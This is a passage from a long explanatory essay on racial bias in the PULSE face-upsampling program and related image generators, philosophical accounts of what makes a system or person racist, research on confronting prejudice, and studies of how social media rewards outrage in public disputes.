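Better engineering cannot fully remove this difference, because two reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. The first requires that every group have the same chance of being reproduced as its own group. The second requires that each group make up the same share of the output as of the input. Suppose a program redraws 800 dogs and 200 cats and gets 90% of each right, which satisfies the first definition. The output then contains 740 dogs, 720 drawn correctly and 20 that were cats. Dogs have fallen from 80% to 74% of the total, which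 violates the second definition. To keep 800 dogs in the output, the program must turn as many dogs into cats as cats into dogs. A cat is then four times as likely as a dog to be drawn wrong, which violates the first definition.

Jalal and colleagues proved that this conflict arises whenever one group makes up more than half of the population and the program cannot perfectly tell its members from the rest. A critic who counts how many Black people come out white and a developer who compares the racial mix of the inputs and outputs can therefore both be right when they reach opposite verdicts on the same program.

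Whether a program meets the first definition also depends on how one divides people into groups. Suppose a program draws white, South Asian and East Asian people as members of their own group 90% of the time, and sometimes confuses the two Asian groups with each other. If "Asian" is treated as a single group, those confusions no longer count as mistakes, so the program draws Asian people as Asian more than 90% of the time and no longer treats them and white people equally. The program could meet the definition under both divisions only if it never confused the two Asian groups.

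This is one reason Jalal and colleagues preferred a stricter version of the second definition, which requires the right proportions for each blurry picture, not just overall. They proved that only posterior sampling meets it for every possible division into groups, without anyone having to list the groups. They acknowledged that minorities would still tend to have higher error rates, and that this approach conflicts with the view that historically oppressed groups deserve particular attention. A developer who holds that view can give small groups more weight, but must first choose those groups.

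Sampling is also only as representative as the generator it uses. Given a picture with no information about race, a perfect sampler built on StyleGAN would draw a Black face only about 4% of the time, the same share as in the training photographs, even if most of the people using it were Black. *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (2024) adds that sampling does not automatically make the pictures equally realistic for every group.

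### PULSE retrained on balanced faces

The cat and dog experiments did not show how PULSE would perform with a balanced set of human faces. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) trained five upsampling programs twice, once on the balanced FairFace set and once on a subset that was more than 80% white. They gave each program 1,400 small portraits, 200 from each of seven racial groups, and used a classifier to label the race of the faces it produced.

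When trained on mostly white faces, PULSE changed the apparent race of 65% of the people, and when trained on balanced faces it still changed 59%. The rate for DDRM, a newer program, fell much more, from 68% to 36%. Posterior sampling did fairly well with both training sets, at 33% and 31%, though its pictures were often blurry. Part of the improvement may have come from the amount of data, because the balanced set had about 87,000 photographs and the skewed one about 20,000. The classifier used to judge race is right about 71% of the time on FairFace as a whole, although the researchers used only test portraits that it had labelled correctly.

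Their most informative test used pictures with no useful information about race, made by averaging the portraits in each group and shrinking the result to 16 pixels. When trained on mostly white faces, PULSE generated nearly all white faces from these pictures. When trained on balanced data, it generated no white faces, and the classifier labelled nearly all of its output Southeast Asian or Latino. Balancing the data changed which groups PULSE generated most often but did not make its output balanced. After balanced training, DDRM and posterior sampling came close to an even mix, though both still generated too few Black faces.

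This is the best evidence that PULSE's search has a bias of its own. It does not exactly reproduce what happened in 2020, because the researchers worked at a lower resolution and had to retrain the face generator, possibly with unsuitable settings. None of the five programs passed their statistical fairness tests, even with balanced training data.

### Newer generators and editors

Other common techniques also favour majorities, including truncation, which makes generated faces look better by keeping them closer to the average face. Maluleke and colleagues found that strong truncation cut the share of Black faces from 4% to zero in a generator trained on StyleGAN's usual photographs. When most of the training faces were Black, truncation increased their share. People who judged the pictures preferred the truncated ones, so a developer who chose the setting by quality alone could remove a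 minority without noticing.

Many recent image programs use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it. In theory, these programs can produce each possible picture as often as its probability dictates, but in practice they only approximate this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared several diffusion methods on an artificial problem with a known answer. Some missed the less likely group of solutions, while others kept it. In a similar exercise, *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) reports that a standard method entirely missed the smallest of three groups. Both exercises used abstract numerical problems, so they show how a minority can disappear but not how often this happens with people's faces. A newer method, described in *Beyond Best-of-k* (2026), preserved a variety of possible pictures when enlarging images 16-fold.

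Skewed output remains common. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested eight text-to-image programs and found that three drew white faces more than 80% of the time, although white people are about 11% of the world's population. *FLUID* (2025), which presents a program for disguising faces in photographs, acknowledges that the program occasionally gives minority faces stereotypically white features, and attributes this partly to the celebrity photographs used to train it.

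*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came close to isolating the effect of a search. The researchers started with generated pictures of people of different races, made from neutral requests such as "a photo of a doctor". They left the generators unchanged and adjusted only the random noise each picture starts from, to raise the picture's score from a program that rates image quality. This turned 76.1% of the non-white people white with one rating program and 89.2% with another, while white people nearly always stayed white. When the researchers searched for low scores instead, non-white people kept their race more often.

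The generators and their training data were the same in both directions, so the change must have come from the goal set for the search. Data was still relevant, because the two rating programs had learned from people's judgments of pictures. But a developer who looked only at the generator's training photographs would have missed the problem.

Programs that edit real portraits show a milder form of this bias. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked three of them for changes such as making the person look like a doctor or a cleaner, and collected 5,040 results. AI models compared the pictures and classified the skin as lightened in 72% to 75% of the edits of Indian and Black people, compared with 44% for white people. Human judges saw less lightening overall in a sample of the edits, but also found that it differed by race. With one editor, adding a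 description of the person's visible features to each request greatly reduced unwanted changes of race for Black and Indian people and made almost no difference for white people. This required no new training data, so the best way to reduce a bias need not be to correct its original cause.

### What each disputant had right

LeCun was right that training data was a major cause. The cat and dog experiments also support his prediction that PULSE would make everyone look African if trained on pictures from Senegal. But that prediction implies that the method matters too. A program that only reproduced the mix in its data would still draw some minority faces, so the mix alone can't explain why *everyone* would look like the majority. His later statement that the bias "clearly comes from the data" was too confident, since PULSE's output remained badly skewed after training on balanced faces.

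Gebru was right that dataset bias did not fully explain why PULSE drew white faces. Her main claim was about the harms of machine learning in general, which these experiments do not test, because they measure how many faces changed and not the effects on people's lives. Klingemann was right that the search method mattered and that one pixelated picture can match many sharp ones. He was wrong if he meant that the data was not to blame, because reversing the mix of cats and dogs in the data reversed PULSE's mistakes.

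PULSE's developers said at the start that the bias was probably inherited from the dataset but might have other causes, and this cautious explanation has held up best. They could have discovered the problem before publication, without knowing its cause, by testing PULSE on a racially mixed set of photographs. Deborah Raji told The Verge that "the negligence of not testing for this situation is astounding", a criticism that applies whether the fault lay in the data or the method.

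## What changes when a system or a person is called racist?

When Desi Cryer joked in 2009 that "Hewlett-Packard computers are racist", nobody disputed that the webcam had followed a white colleague's face and not his. Whether his sentence was true depends on what racism is. Some philosophers define it by people's attitudes, others by how institutions distribute harm. A user thinking of harm can regard the word as a plain description, while an engineer thinking of attitudes hears an accusation of hatred.

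### Ill will, serious wrongs and unjust structures

In *The Heart of Racism* (1996), the philosopher Jorge Garcia argued that racism lies in the will. On his account, its central form is hatred or ill will towards people because of their race, but caring too little about them for that reason also counts. An institution becomes racist when such attitudes in the people who design or run it shape what it does.

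On Garcia's account, unequal error rates cannot make a program racist because it has no will, but its makers' or users' decisions might be racist. British police chiefs dropped the stricter match threshold although they knew that it reduced the racial bias in their search program. If they did so because they cared less about wrong matches when the person was Black, Garcia could call the decision racist even if nobody involved hated anyone. If they would have made the same decision whoever was wrongly matched, it might have been reckless or unjust, but not racist. Their motive is unclear from the documents that journalists saw, which mention both the bias and the leads lost under the stricter threshold.

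Lawrence Blum, in *"I'm Not a Racist, But..."* (2002), also ties racism to antipathy towards a racial group or to treating it as inferior. He argues that people should keep the word for serious wrongs, because using it for every racial problem weakens its force and discourages people from talking about race. He suggests terms such as racial ignorance, insensitivity or injustice for other failings. He also warns against concluding that someone is a racist because they did something racist, since a person may tell a racist joke without being a racist.

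In Blum's terms, a developer who never tested a face detector on dark skin might be racially ignorant. The Google Photos label "gorillas" is a harder case because it repeated an old racist insult, though nobody at the company had chosen to make it. A critic could use Blum's distinction to call the label racist without implying that its makers were.

Sally Haslanger argued in *Oppressions: Racial and Other* (2004) that an institution can oppress people without any individual oppressor. Roughly, this happens when the institution creates or sustains an unjust relation between a group and others, and that relation disadvantages the group's members in a way that is not accidentally linked to their membership. Her definition does not mention intent, but it does require injustice, so error rates alone are not enough here either. A critic of the police program would have to argue that its errors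 add to an unjust burden. The critic could point to the custody database, since the people at risk of a false match are those whom police have arrested before.

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin applies a structural view to technology in *Race After Technology* (2019). She coined "the New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South, to describe technologies that reproduce old inequalities but that people consider more objective than what they replaced. Benjamin thinks racism does not require hateful people, and she objects to dismissing these technologies' failures as glitches, because they can reveal whom the designers treated as the normal user. On her account, Cryer's joke could be literally true. Better accuracy would not necessarily help, because police who use a program mainly to watch Black neighbourhoods would watch them more effectively if it missed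 fewer faces.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "racist". Garcia can agree that a police search is unjust without calling it racist, and Haslanger treats wrongs by individuals as separate from unjust structures, so she need not accuse any programmer. But people fight over the word because it also assigns blame. One objection to Garcia is that motives are hard to prove, so an institution could harm one race for decades without being called racist. The structural accounts face a different problem, since most listeners still hear a charge of personal vice, and a speaker who means only the outcome may condemn people without showing that they did anything wrong. Both objections seem to be good reasons for speakers to explain which meaning they intend. ITIF was talking about error rates when it called the best face recognition programs "neither racist nor sexist". Garcia could not call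 any program racist, however bad its error rates, while Benjamin could call a program racist even if its error rates were equal across groups.

*We cannot empathize with what we do not recognize* reports three South African studies in which participants judged structural racism against Black people to be less severe than racism between individuals. The studies come from one country and did not concern technology, but they suggest that some audiences take a complaint less seriously once they understand that it is about structural racism and accuses nobody in particular.

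### Outrage at people and at algorithms

Experiments on hiring give more direct evidence of how much perceived motives matter. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) had participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women. The harm to the women was the same in both versions, but some participants read that a human resources specialist had systematically given women lower ratings, and others that a self-learning algorithm had done so.

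In the main test of outrage, with 770 Americans, the average was 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. The gap has a Cohen's *d* of 0.42, between the conventional values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Participants also attributed less prejudice to the algorithm, and this statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage.

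The researchers had first tested about 240 people, found no significant difference and then enlarged the sample, which is a reason for some caution. However, they found the same pattern in five further studies. Two were about racial discrimination, with effects of 0.80 among 122 participants and 0.39 among 240. The largest, with 1,503 people in Britain, was about women and gave an effect of only 0.26.

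People can be less outraged by an algorithm's decision than by a person's and still blame the company. In a study of 458 people, participants disliked the use of an algorithm to screen applicants even before they heard of any discrimination. Learning about the discrimination raised their outrage at the company by 41 points if an algorithm was responsible and by 49 if a person was. Their final outrage was 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the person, which was not a statistically significant difference. Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, outrage was again lower for the algorithm (*d* = 0.34), but the workers were about equally likely in both cases to want an apology, an internal audit and more effort to hire women.

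Bigman and colleagues ran an experiment closely relevant to accusations against developers. They kept the algorithm's behaviour constant and varied what 783 participants knew about the company that programmed it. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who discriminated | Prejudice attributed | Moral outrage |
|---|---|---|
| A human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company known as hostile to women | 5.05 | 5.83 |
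| An algorithm, with nothing said about its makers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company known as fair to women | 3.79 | 4.96 |

Learning about the makers' workplace was enough to make participants as outraged at the algorithm as they were at a human being. The gap between the hostile and the fair company was large (*d* = 0.79), although participants learned nothing about how either had built or tested its program. Some may have reasoned that sexist programmers write sexist programs. Others may have disliked the company and let that affect all their other judgements, a possibility that the researchers acknowledge. Either way, a critic who adds something discreditable about a program's makers to a table of error rates may well make readers angrier without showing them anything new about the program.

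Describing a program as though it had opinions seems to make people see it as more prejudiced without making them angrier. When Bigman and colleagues described an algorithm as humanlike, with its own tastes and beliefs, participants' ratings of its prejudice rose from 46 to 60 out of 100, while their outrage stayed at 52. If this carries over to racial disputes, calling a program racist could have the same effect, but none of the eight main studies compared the word "racist" with a milder one.

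The central finding is also in dispute. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster with one author in common, reported four studies with 1,252 participants. In these studies, by contrast, people attributed more sexist motives to an algorithm than to a human for the same discriminatory act. People therefore may not always excuse machines. In both sets of studies, perceived motives affected how people judged the act.

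### What happens to people after a confrontation

Confronting a person differs from criticising a program, because the person can feel guilty, get angry or change. Czopp, Monteith and Mark (2006) ran three experiments on confronting people about bias. *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Wood, Persson and colleagues, 2025) describes the task they used. Participants saw photographs with short descriptions and guessed something about each person. A Black man who "can be found behind bars", for example, might be a criminal or a bartender. A supposed fellow participant then objected to their stereotypical answers, and they did the task again.

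The objections, especially hostile ones, made participants feel more negative toward the objector and think less of them. But participants also felt bad about themselves and afterwards gave fewer stereotypical answers than people nobody had confronted. This happened whether the objection was hostile or mild, and whether it came from a Black or a white person. In the third experiment, confronted participants also reported less prejudiced attitudes.

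In Western Washington University's *Lessons in the Delicate Art of Confronting Offensive Speech*, Czopp compares harsh confrontations, such as "That's racist!", with mild ones, such as "Shouldn't everyone be treated the same?" He said the wording may affect how angry and defensive people are at first, but they usually show less race-based attitudes later. His co-author Monteith has written that the confronter's loss of popularity does not interfere "in the least" with the reduction in bias, so people have to choose between being liked and having a chance of changing someone's behaviour.

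Later research broadly supports them. Wood and colleagues combined 91 measurements from 36 samples and found that confrontation reduced bias by 0.54, on a scale very similar to Cohen's *d*. Argumentative confrontations did no better or worse than purely educational ones. Confrontation had its strongest effect on the use of stereotypes and no significant effect on prejudiced beliefs. Results varied so much that the researchers would expect a new study's true effect to fall anywhere from −0.27 to 1.34, so a confrontation could sometimes do nothing or increase bias.

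A person who feels threatened may resist, and some researchers have looked for physical signs of threat. In *Overcoming the threat of anti-bias interventions*, van Nunspeet, Veenstra and colleagues (2025) told 101 students at a Dutch university that students tend to underrate female teachers, and told about half of them that their own recent ratings had shown this bias. The students then spoke about the problem while sensors recorded their heart activity. Resistance in the blood vessels, a sign of threat, rose above its resting level among those who had heard about their own bias, but did not rise significantly among the others.

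This is weak evidence that the personal message caused the threat, because a direct comparison of the two groups showed no significant difference. It is also unclear whether the message discouraged people. Students who had heard about their own bias more often offered to take an active part in addressing the problem, but they also more often said that they had other things to do. They accepted the feedback as factual while denying that it reflected their true values. At least in this setting, people could admit a pattern of bias in their actions without accepting a judgment of their character.

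When the researchers then asked students how the university could achieve fair ratings, the students showed less physical sign of threat than when asked how to meet an obligation to prevent unfair ones. The wording did not affect how much students said they would watch for bias in themselves. Personality may also matter. *White Participants' Perceptions of Implicit Bias Interventions in U.S. Courts* cites some evidence that people who tend to resist pressure become less willing to act against bias, particularly after feedback about their own bias.

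### From the laboratory to a public dispute

Participants in the stereotype experiments were confronted about answers they had just written, so they could hardly deny them. Monteith and other psychologists have argued that confrontation reduces bias only if the person accepts that the charge is valid. This is plausible, although Wood and colleagues found that nobody had tested it directly. The disputes over Rekognition and PULSE were mainly about whether the charge was valid. Because the charge was true of almost every participant in the experiments, they cannot show how an accusation affects someone who sincerely, and perhaps correctly, believes it is false.

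The audience is another difference. Of the 91 measurements that Wood and colleagues collected, only 11 came from public confrontations, in three studies. Witnesses might make an accusation more effective by showing that other people disapprove of prejudice, or less effective by giving the accused a reputation to defend. The average effect in public was not significantly different from zero, but with so few studies, this is weak evidence either way.

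The only field evidence came from a Twitter experiment in which Munger (2016) used automated accounts to reply to people who had posted racial slurs. The replies reminded them that such language hurts real people. Users posted fewer slurs only when the account appeared to belong to someone outside the group they had insulted, and the effect had disappeared after two months. The experiment resembles a public dispute more than a laboratory task does, but one polite reply to an anonymous abuser is still very different from hundreds of professionals criticising a named scientist.

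The participants were also unlike the people in these disputes. Their median age was about 19, nearly all were white, and all but one of the samples came from the United States. Kroeper (2020), in *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire*, pointed out that the earlier experiments were all conducted where people strongly supported equality. Almost none of them measured the effect on onlookers, who far outnumber the accused in a public dispute. Selvanathan and Lickel (2019), in *A Field Study Around a Racial Justice Protest on a College Campus*, studied uninvolved students and concluded that a protest might provoke an immediate backlash among those who already see little injustice.

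Finally, these experiments measure a person's later bias. A company can repair a face system without its managers' attitudes changing, and a developer who feels guilty may still not know how to fix the program. The finding that harsh words reduce bias about as well as gentle ones therefore can't show which tone makes a company release a better product.

### Is it fair to ask for calm?

Critics accused LeCun of tone policing when he appealed for "non-emotional" discussion in 2020. The argument for that charge is that the stakes are unequal. Someone whom police have wrongly matched has a reason to be angry that the program's developer lacks, so a rule that only calm people may speak can silence the person with the complaint without restricting the developer. The rule also lets the developer avoid any complaint by criticizing its manner. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness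 of Anger* (2018) that anger can be the right response to a real injustice even when it doesn't help the angry person's cause. She considers having to choose between fitting anger and useful calm a further injustice.

People also have reasons to object other than persuading the offender, and an angry reply that changes nobody's mind may still help the critic. *Honour across borders* notes that confrontation can be a way of coping with racism. Wood and colleagues cite a study in which confrontation was the most effective way for Korean adults in Canada to reduce distress.

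The opposing argument is strongest when it concerns bad faith rather than volume. Both guilty and innocent people deny charges of racism, so a denial is not evidence either way. If critics treat a developer's denial as proof of guilt and a technical explanation as evasion, innocent developers have no way to clear themselves. Developers who find a racial gap in their own product would then have a reason to keep quiet about it, since publishing the figures would look like a confession. How often this happens is unknown, but the incentive is real and would make faults harder to find.

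These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because an angry critic need not presume bad faith. A critic can say "This is outrageous, and you should have tested it" and still believe the failure was an honest mistake, whereas a calm remark such as "The team evidently does not consider Black customers important" accuses people of contempt. Some research links speaking up with a hopeful view of the offender. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Confront Prejudice Only When They Believe Others’ Personalities Can Change* describes a Stanford experiment in which women and ethnic minority students received a biased remark in an online chat from "Matt", who was really a researcher. Those who believed that personalities can change were more likely to object. Live Science's *Confronting Racial Bias Has Surprising Motivation* reports a further study in which reading an article that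 supported this belief made people more likely to say they would confront bias.

Srinivasan's defence of anger also leaves much open to dispute. Anger fits only if somebody has committed a wrong, and a critic can be rightly angry about a false match but mistaken about who caused it. The accused must therefore be able to contest the facts. They can do so while the critic is still angry, and they can answer the complaint before objecting to its wording, if they object to the wording at all.

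### Separating the system from its makers

Critics can respect both arguments by making the claim about the system separately from any claim about its makers. Buolamwini and Gebru came close to this in Gender Shades, where they left the cause of the error rates open. But a measured claim about a product doesn't guarantee a calm reply. Amazon reacted angrily to the follow-up audit, which used much the same method.

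It helps to divide claims about makers further, into what they did and why they did it. In the British case, there is good evidence that the error rates were unequal and that police chiefs decided to drop the stricter setting. The published evidence is insufficient to show that they did so out of indifference to Black people. Someone can be furious about the error rates and the decision, and blame the chiefs for the decision, without assuming a motive. Deborah Raji likewise accused PULSE's developers of negligence for not running a test, without making a claim about their feelings toward anyone.

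Separating criticism of a system from criticism of a person does not settle every dispute. Gebru's complaint that prominent researchers did not listen was about people from the start, and no experiment on training data could have answered it. A follower of Haslanger or Benjamin might add that decisions about whom to photograph, hire and test are part of the system, so a critic who discusses only the software leaves out most of the problem. That is a good reason to examine those decisions, which can be done without guessing at anyone's feelings.

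In practice, companies may benefit when critics blame only the software. Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men whether a company that had rejected female applicants was liable for intentional discrimination. Support for liability averaged 67 out of 100 when a human specialist had rated the women and 49 when an algorithm had (*d* = 0.61). The law required proof of intent, so the participants may have reasoned correctly. But someone at the company had chosen to use the algorithm, and critics who want that person held responsible for the choice have to say so.

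## Why do social media reward the harshest side of a dispute?

Most of the confrontation experiments had no audience, whereas hundreds of people joined in when LeCun and Gebru argued on Twitter. Someone writes a public post, a program ranks it among the other posts in users' feeds, some users share it, people who missed the start of the conversation read it, and an opponent answers in front of them all. Researchers who studied these steps have often found some advantage for anger or hostility. The effects are mostly modest, and some are disputed. Nearly all the studies are about politics, mainly American politics on Facebook or Twitter (which became X in July 2023), so applying them to quarrels among researchers takes further assumptions.

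### Likes and the wording of posts

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether likes and shares lead people to express more moral outrage. They trained a program to recognise posts that express anger or disgust at a perceived wrong and blame someone for it, then ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. If users' outraged posts got twice as many likes and shares as usual, they expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted, or roughly one extra outraged post for every 40.

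Twitter records alone could not show that the likes caused the change, so the team also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 posts from an imaginary network, then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged or a neutral political tweet, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more and more often. In the second, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to choose those. People can therefore learn either restraint or outrage from likes, depending on what the audience rewards.

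The posts that participants had scrolled through also affected which tweets they chose. When three-quarters of those posts expressed outrage, most participants chose a tweet that did too on their first try, before receiving any likes, so they seem to have copied what looked normal.

### What the ranking program selects

Under engagement-based ranking, a program predicts which posts a user will react to and shows those first. In April 2023, Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of reaction, including whether the user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. A reply counts as a reaction whether it agrees with the post or objects to it.

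Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited this program with 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts Twitter selected for each user and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the posts in mixed order. The table shows how Twitter's selection differed from the most recent posts in standard deviations, a scale much like Cohen's *d*.

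| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political posts that Twitter selected were also more hostile to the other party (+0.24) and left readers with a worse opinion of it. Users' choice of whom to follow cannot explain these differences, since the comparison posts all came from accounts they followed. Users also liked the program's political selection less than the most recent posts, so it was not simply showing them what they wanted. In Twitter's own tests, however, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

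Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's posts by what the user had asked to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents remained about as common, which suggests that many users objected more to hostility toward their own side than to hostility in general.

A company may also lose business by ranking posts differently. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) cites a New York Times report about Facebook's internal research, which found that posts users rated "bad for the world" got more engagement. When Facebook tested a feature that ranked such posts lower, engagement fell, and the company did not adopt the feature.

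### Which posts people share

The best-known study of sharing, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017), analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. The researchers counted moral words such as "duty", emotional words such as "fear", and words that are both, such as "hate". Each extra word that was both moral and emotional went with about 20% more retweets, after the researchers adjusted for the tweeter's follower count and a few other features. In the gun control and climate debates, these words helped a post spread more on the tweeter's own political side than on the other.

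Harsh language did not always go with more retweets. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each negative word that was both moral and emotional was associated with 13% fewer retweets, and each positive one with 92% more. Most people tweeting about the issue were in favour of same-sex marriage, and many were celebrating.

In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) doubted that such correlations mean much. They reproduced the 2017 result from the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets, on subjects such as COVID-19, #MeToo and Brexit. Before they added controls, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six. They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that people share posts containing the letters X, Y and Z. The letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections,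 and they were a better predictor than moral-emotional words in five of the six.

Nobody believes that the letters cause sharing. They may partly reflect something else, such as the length of a post, and the same could be true of a count of angry words. The 2017 study therefore does not prove that a writer who adds an angry word will gain readers.

The original researchers responded with more data. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025), by Brady, Rathje and colleagues, repeated the study on 849,266 messages. The topics included the death of George Floyd, according to Tech Policy Press' *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook, Twitter*, which covered an earlier version. FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in a database of replications, combines all available studies and estimates 13% more sharing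 per word, with a plausible range of 6% to 20%. The pattern is probably real and somewhat smaller than first reported, but it is still a correlation, so the objection about causes still applies.

The result also depends on how researchers detect moral language. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead of a word list on the three original collections and Burton's six. Posts with moral content got significantly more retweets in seven of the nine. For #MeToo, moral content was associated with 9% less sharing when measured with the word list, but 92% more when measured with the language model. The model was only slightly more accurate than the word lists at recognising moral content (72% against 68% to 70%), so it is hard to be confident in the much larger effects.

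Mentioning opponents seems to matter more for sharing than emotional wording does. Rathje and colleagues examined 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the other political side, such as a politician's name or the label "leftist", was associated with 67% higher odds of a post being shared, compared with 10% for each moral-emotional word. Words about the author's own side had no clear effect. On Facebook, posts that mentioned the other side also drew many more "angry" reactions.

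A mention is not always an attack, however. One of the most shared posts in the collection announced that President Trump had been impeached, and people may have shared it because it was important news. Counting names also cannot separate the effect of a post's wording from the effect of the event it describes. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) analysed 43,932 headlines to get closer to the cause, and concluded that negative wording and group labels each add to a headline's appeal.

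### How outsiders read a quarrel

People who read a post during a dispute have to guess how angry its author is. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared readers' guesses with what authors said they felt. The researchers contacted people who had just tweeted about American politics and asked how outraged and how happy they were. The authors answered within 15 minutes of posting, according to *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), a news report on the study. PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (2023) gives the sample as 333 authors and 650 observers. The observers judged the authors to be more outraged than they said they were, but did not overestimate their happiness.

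The observers may have misread the tweets, or the authors may have written more angrily than they felt. In a report carried by Nordot, Brady said that exaggeration could not fully explain the gap, but that the study was not designed to separate the two causes. The authors might also have played down their anger when a researcher asked about it.

The team then showed other participants feeds full of tweets whose anger readers tend to overestimate. These participants thought the whole network was more outraged and that outrage was more socially acceptable. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks..."*, found that the researchers had accidentally duplicated some of the data in the first three of their five studies. He corrected the error and got the same results.

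A newcomer who thinks everyone is furious may decide that fury is the normal way to join in. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* reports that people feel a stronger urge to punish when they believe others condemn the same act. It suggests that a few critics could draw in onlookers until the punishment is out of proportion to the offence.

The best evidence that a feed itself changes readers' feelings comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2024, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic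 practices. For a week, one group saw 91% fewer of these posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more than its own control group.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party about 2 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it about 2.5 degrees colder. While reading, the first group's anger fell by about 5 points out of 100, and the second group's rose by about the same amount. The experiment had no significant effect on emotions reported in a survey after it ended.

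One result of this experiment conflicts with the idea that hostility increases engagement. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Removing most of the hostile posts also made no significant difference to how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. This does not quite contradict the Twitter audit, which was based on readers' answers about anger. Piccardi's model was used to detect partisan and antidemocratic attitudes, and an angry post may express neither. Still, a platform might be able to show less hostility without losing many users.

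### How much of the hostility comes from the platform?

The largest experiments on feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first. Milli and colleagues report that this study found no significant effect on how users felt about the two parties, even after three months. Another team changed how much users saw from like-minded sources on Facebook and also found no effect on polarisation.

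These results count against the claim that ranking is a main cause of political hatred, but they are less informative about whether ranking makes public arguments harsher. The researchers changed only some users' feeds, so the experiments could not show what would happen if millions of people stopped learning from a ranked feed what to post. They also measured a lasting attitude, but a brief rise in anger might be enough to worsen a quarrel, because an angry reply takes only a minute to write. Neither these experiments nor Piccardi's measured how harsh people's replies were.

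Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events drove every major shift in political hostility on American Twitter in 2020. Users in the most hostile and politically uniform networks magnified these events but did not start the shifts. Because the PULSE dispute broke out less than four weeks after George Floyd's murder, much of the anger around it would probably have existed under any ranking system.

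Some people are also hostile wherever they are. *Social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal and less democratic societies* (2026), a survey across many countries, found that the same status-driven people were hostile online and face to face. The survey relied on self-reports. If these were accurate, one effect of platforms is to show existing hostility to more people.

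### Why two people who prefer calm may both escalate

An exchange can turn nasty even if neither person wants a fight. Suppose two researchers, Ann and Ben, disagree about a faulty image program, and each must decide whether to write calmly or harshly. If both are calm, each gets 6 points, because they learn something and stay on good terms. If only one is harsh, each gets 3 points, and if both are harsh, neither gets any.

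In public, onlookers add or subtract points. A harsh post wins its writer some support. Anyone who stays calm while the other person is harsh loses 2 points, because onlookers think the calm person is backing down. The table gives Ann's total, and Ben's is the same with the names swapped. All the numbers are invented.

| | In private | In public, if harshness earns 2 points | In public, if harshness earns 4 points |
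|---|---|---|---|
| Both calm | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ann harsh, Ben calm | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Ann calm, Ben harsh | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Both harsh | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In private, Ann does better by staying calm whatever Ben does. When harshness earns 4 extra points, she does better by being harsh whatever he does. If he is calm, she gets 7 points instead of 6, and if he is harsh, she gets 4 instead of 1. Ben faces the same choice. So both write harshly and get 4 points each, although each would have got 6 if both had stayed calm. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

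When harshness earns only 2 points, the outcome depends on what Ann and Ben expect of each other. Ann should stay calm if she expects Ben to stay calm (6 points instead of 5), but be harsh if she expects him to be harsh (2 instead of 1). With these numbers, she should be harsh whenever she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that he will be. If she overestimates his anger, as readers did in the 2023 study, she may start a fight that neither of them wanted.

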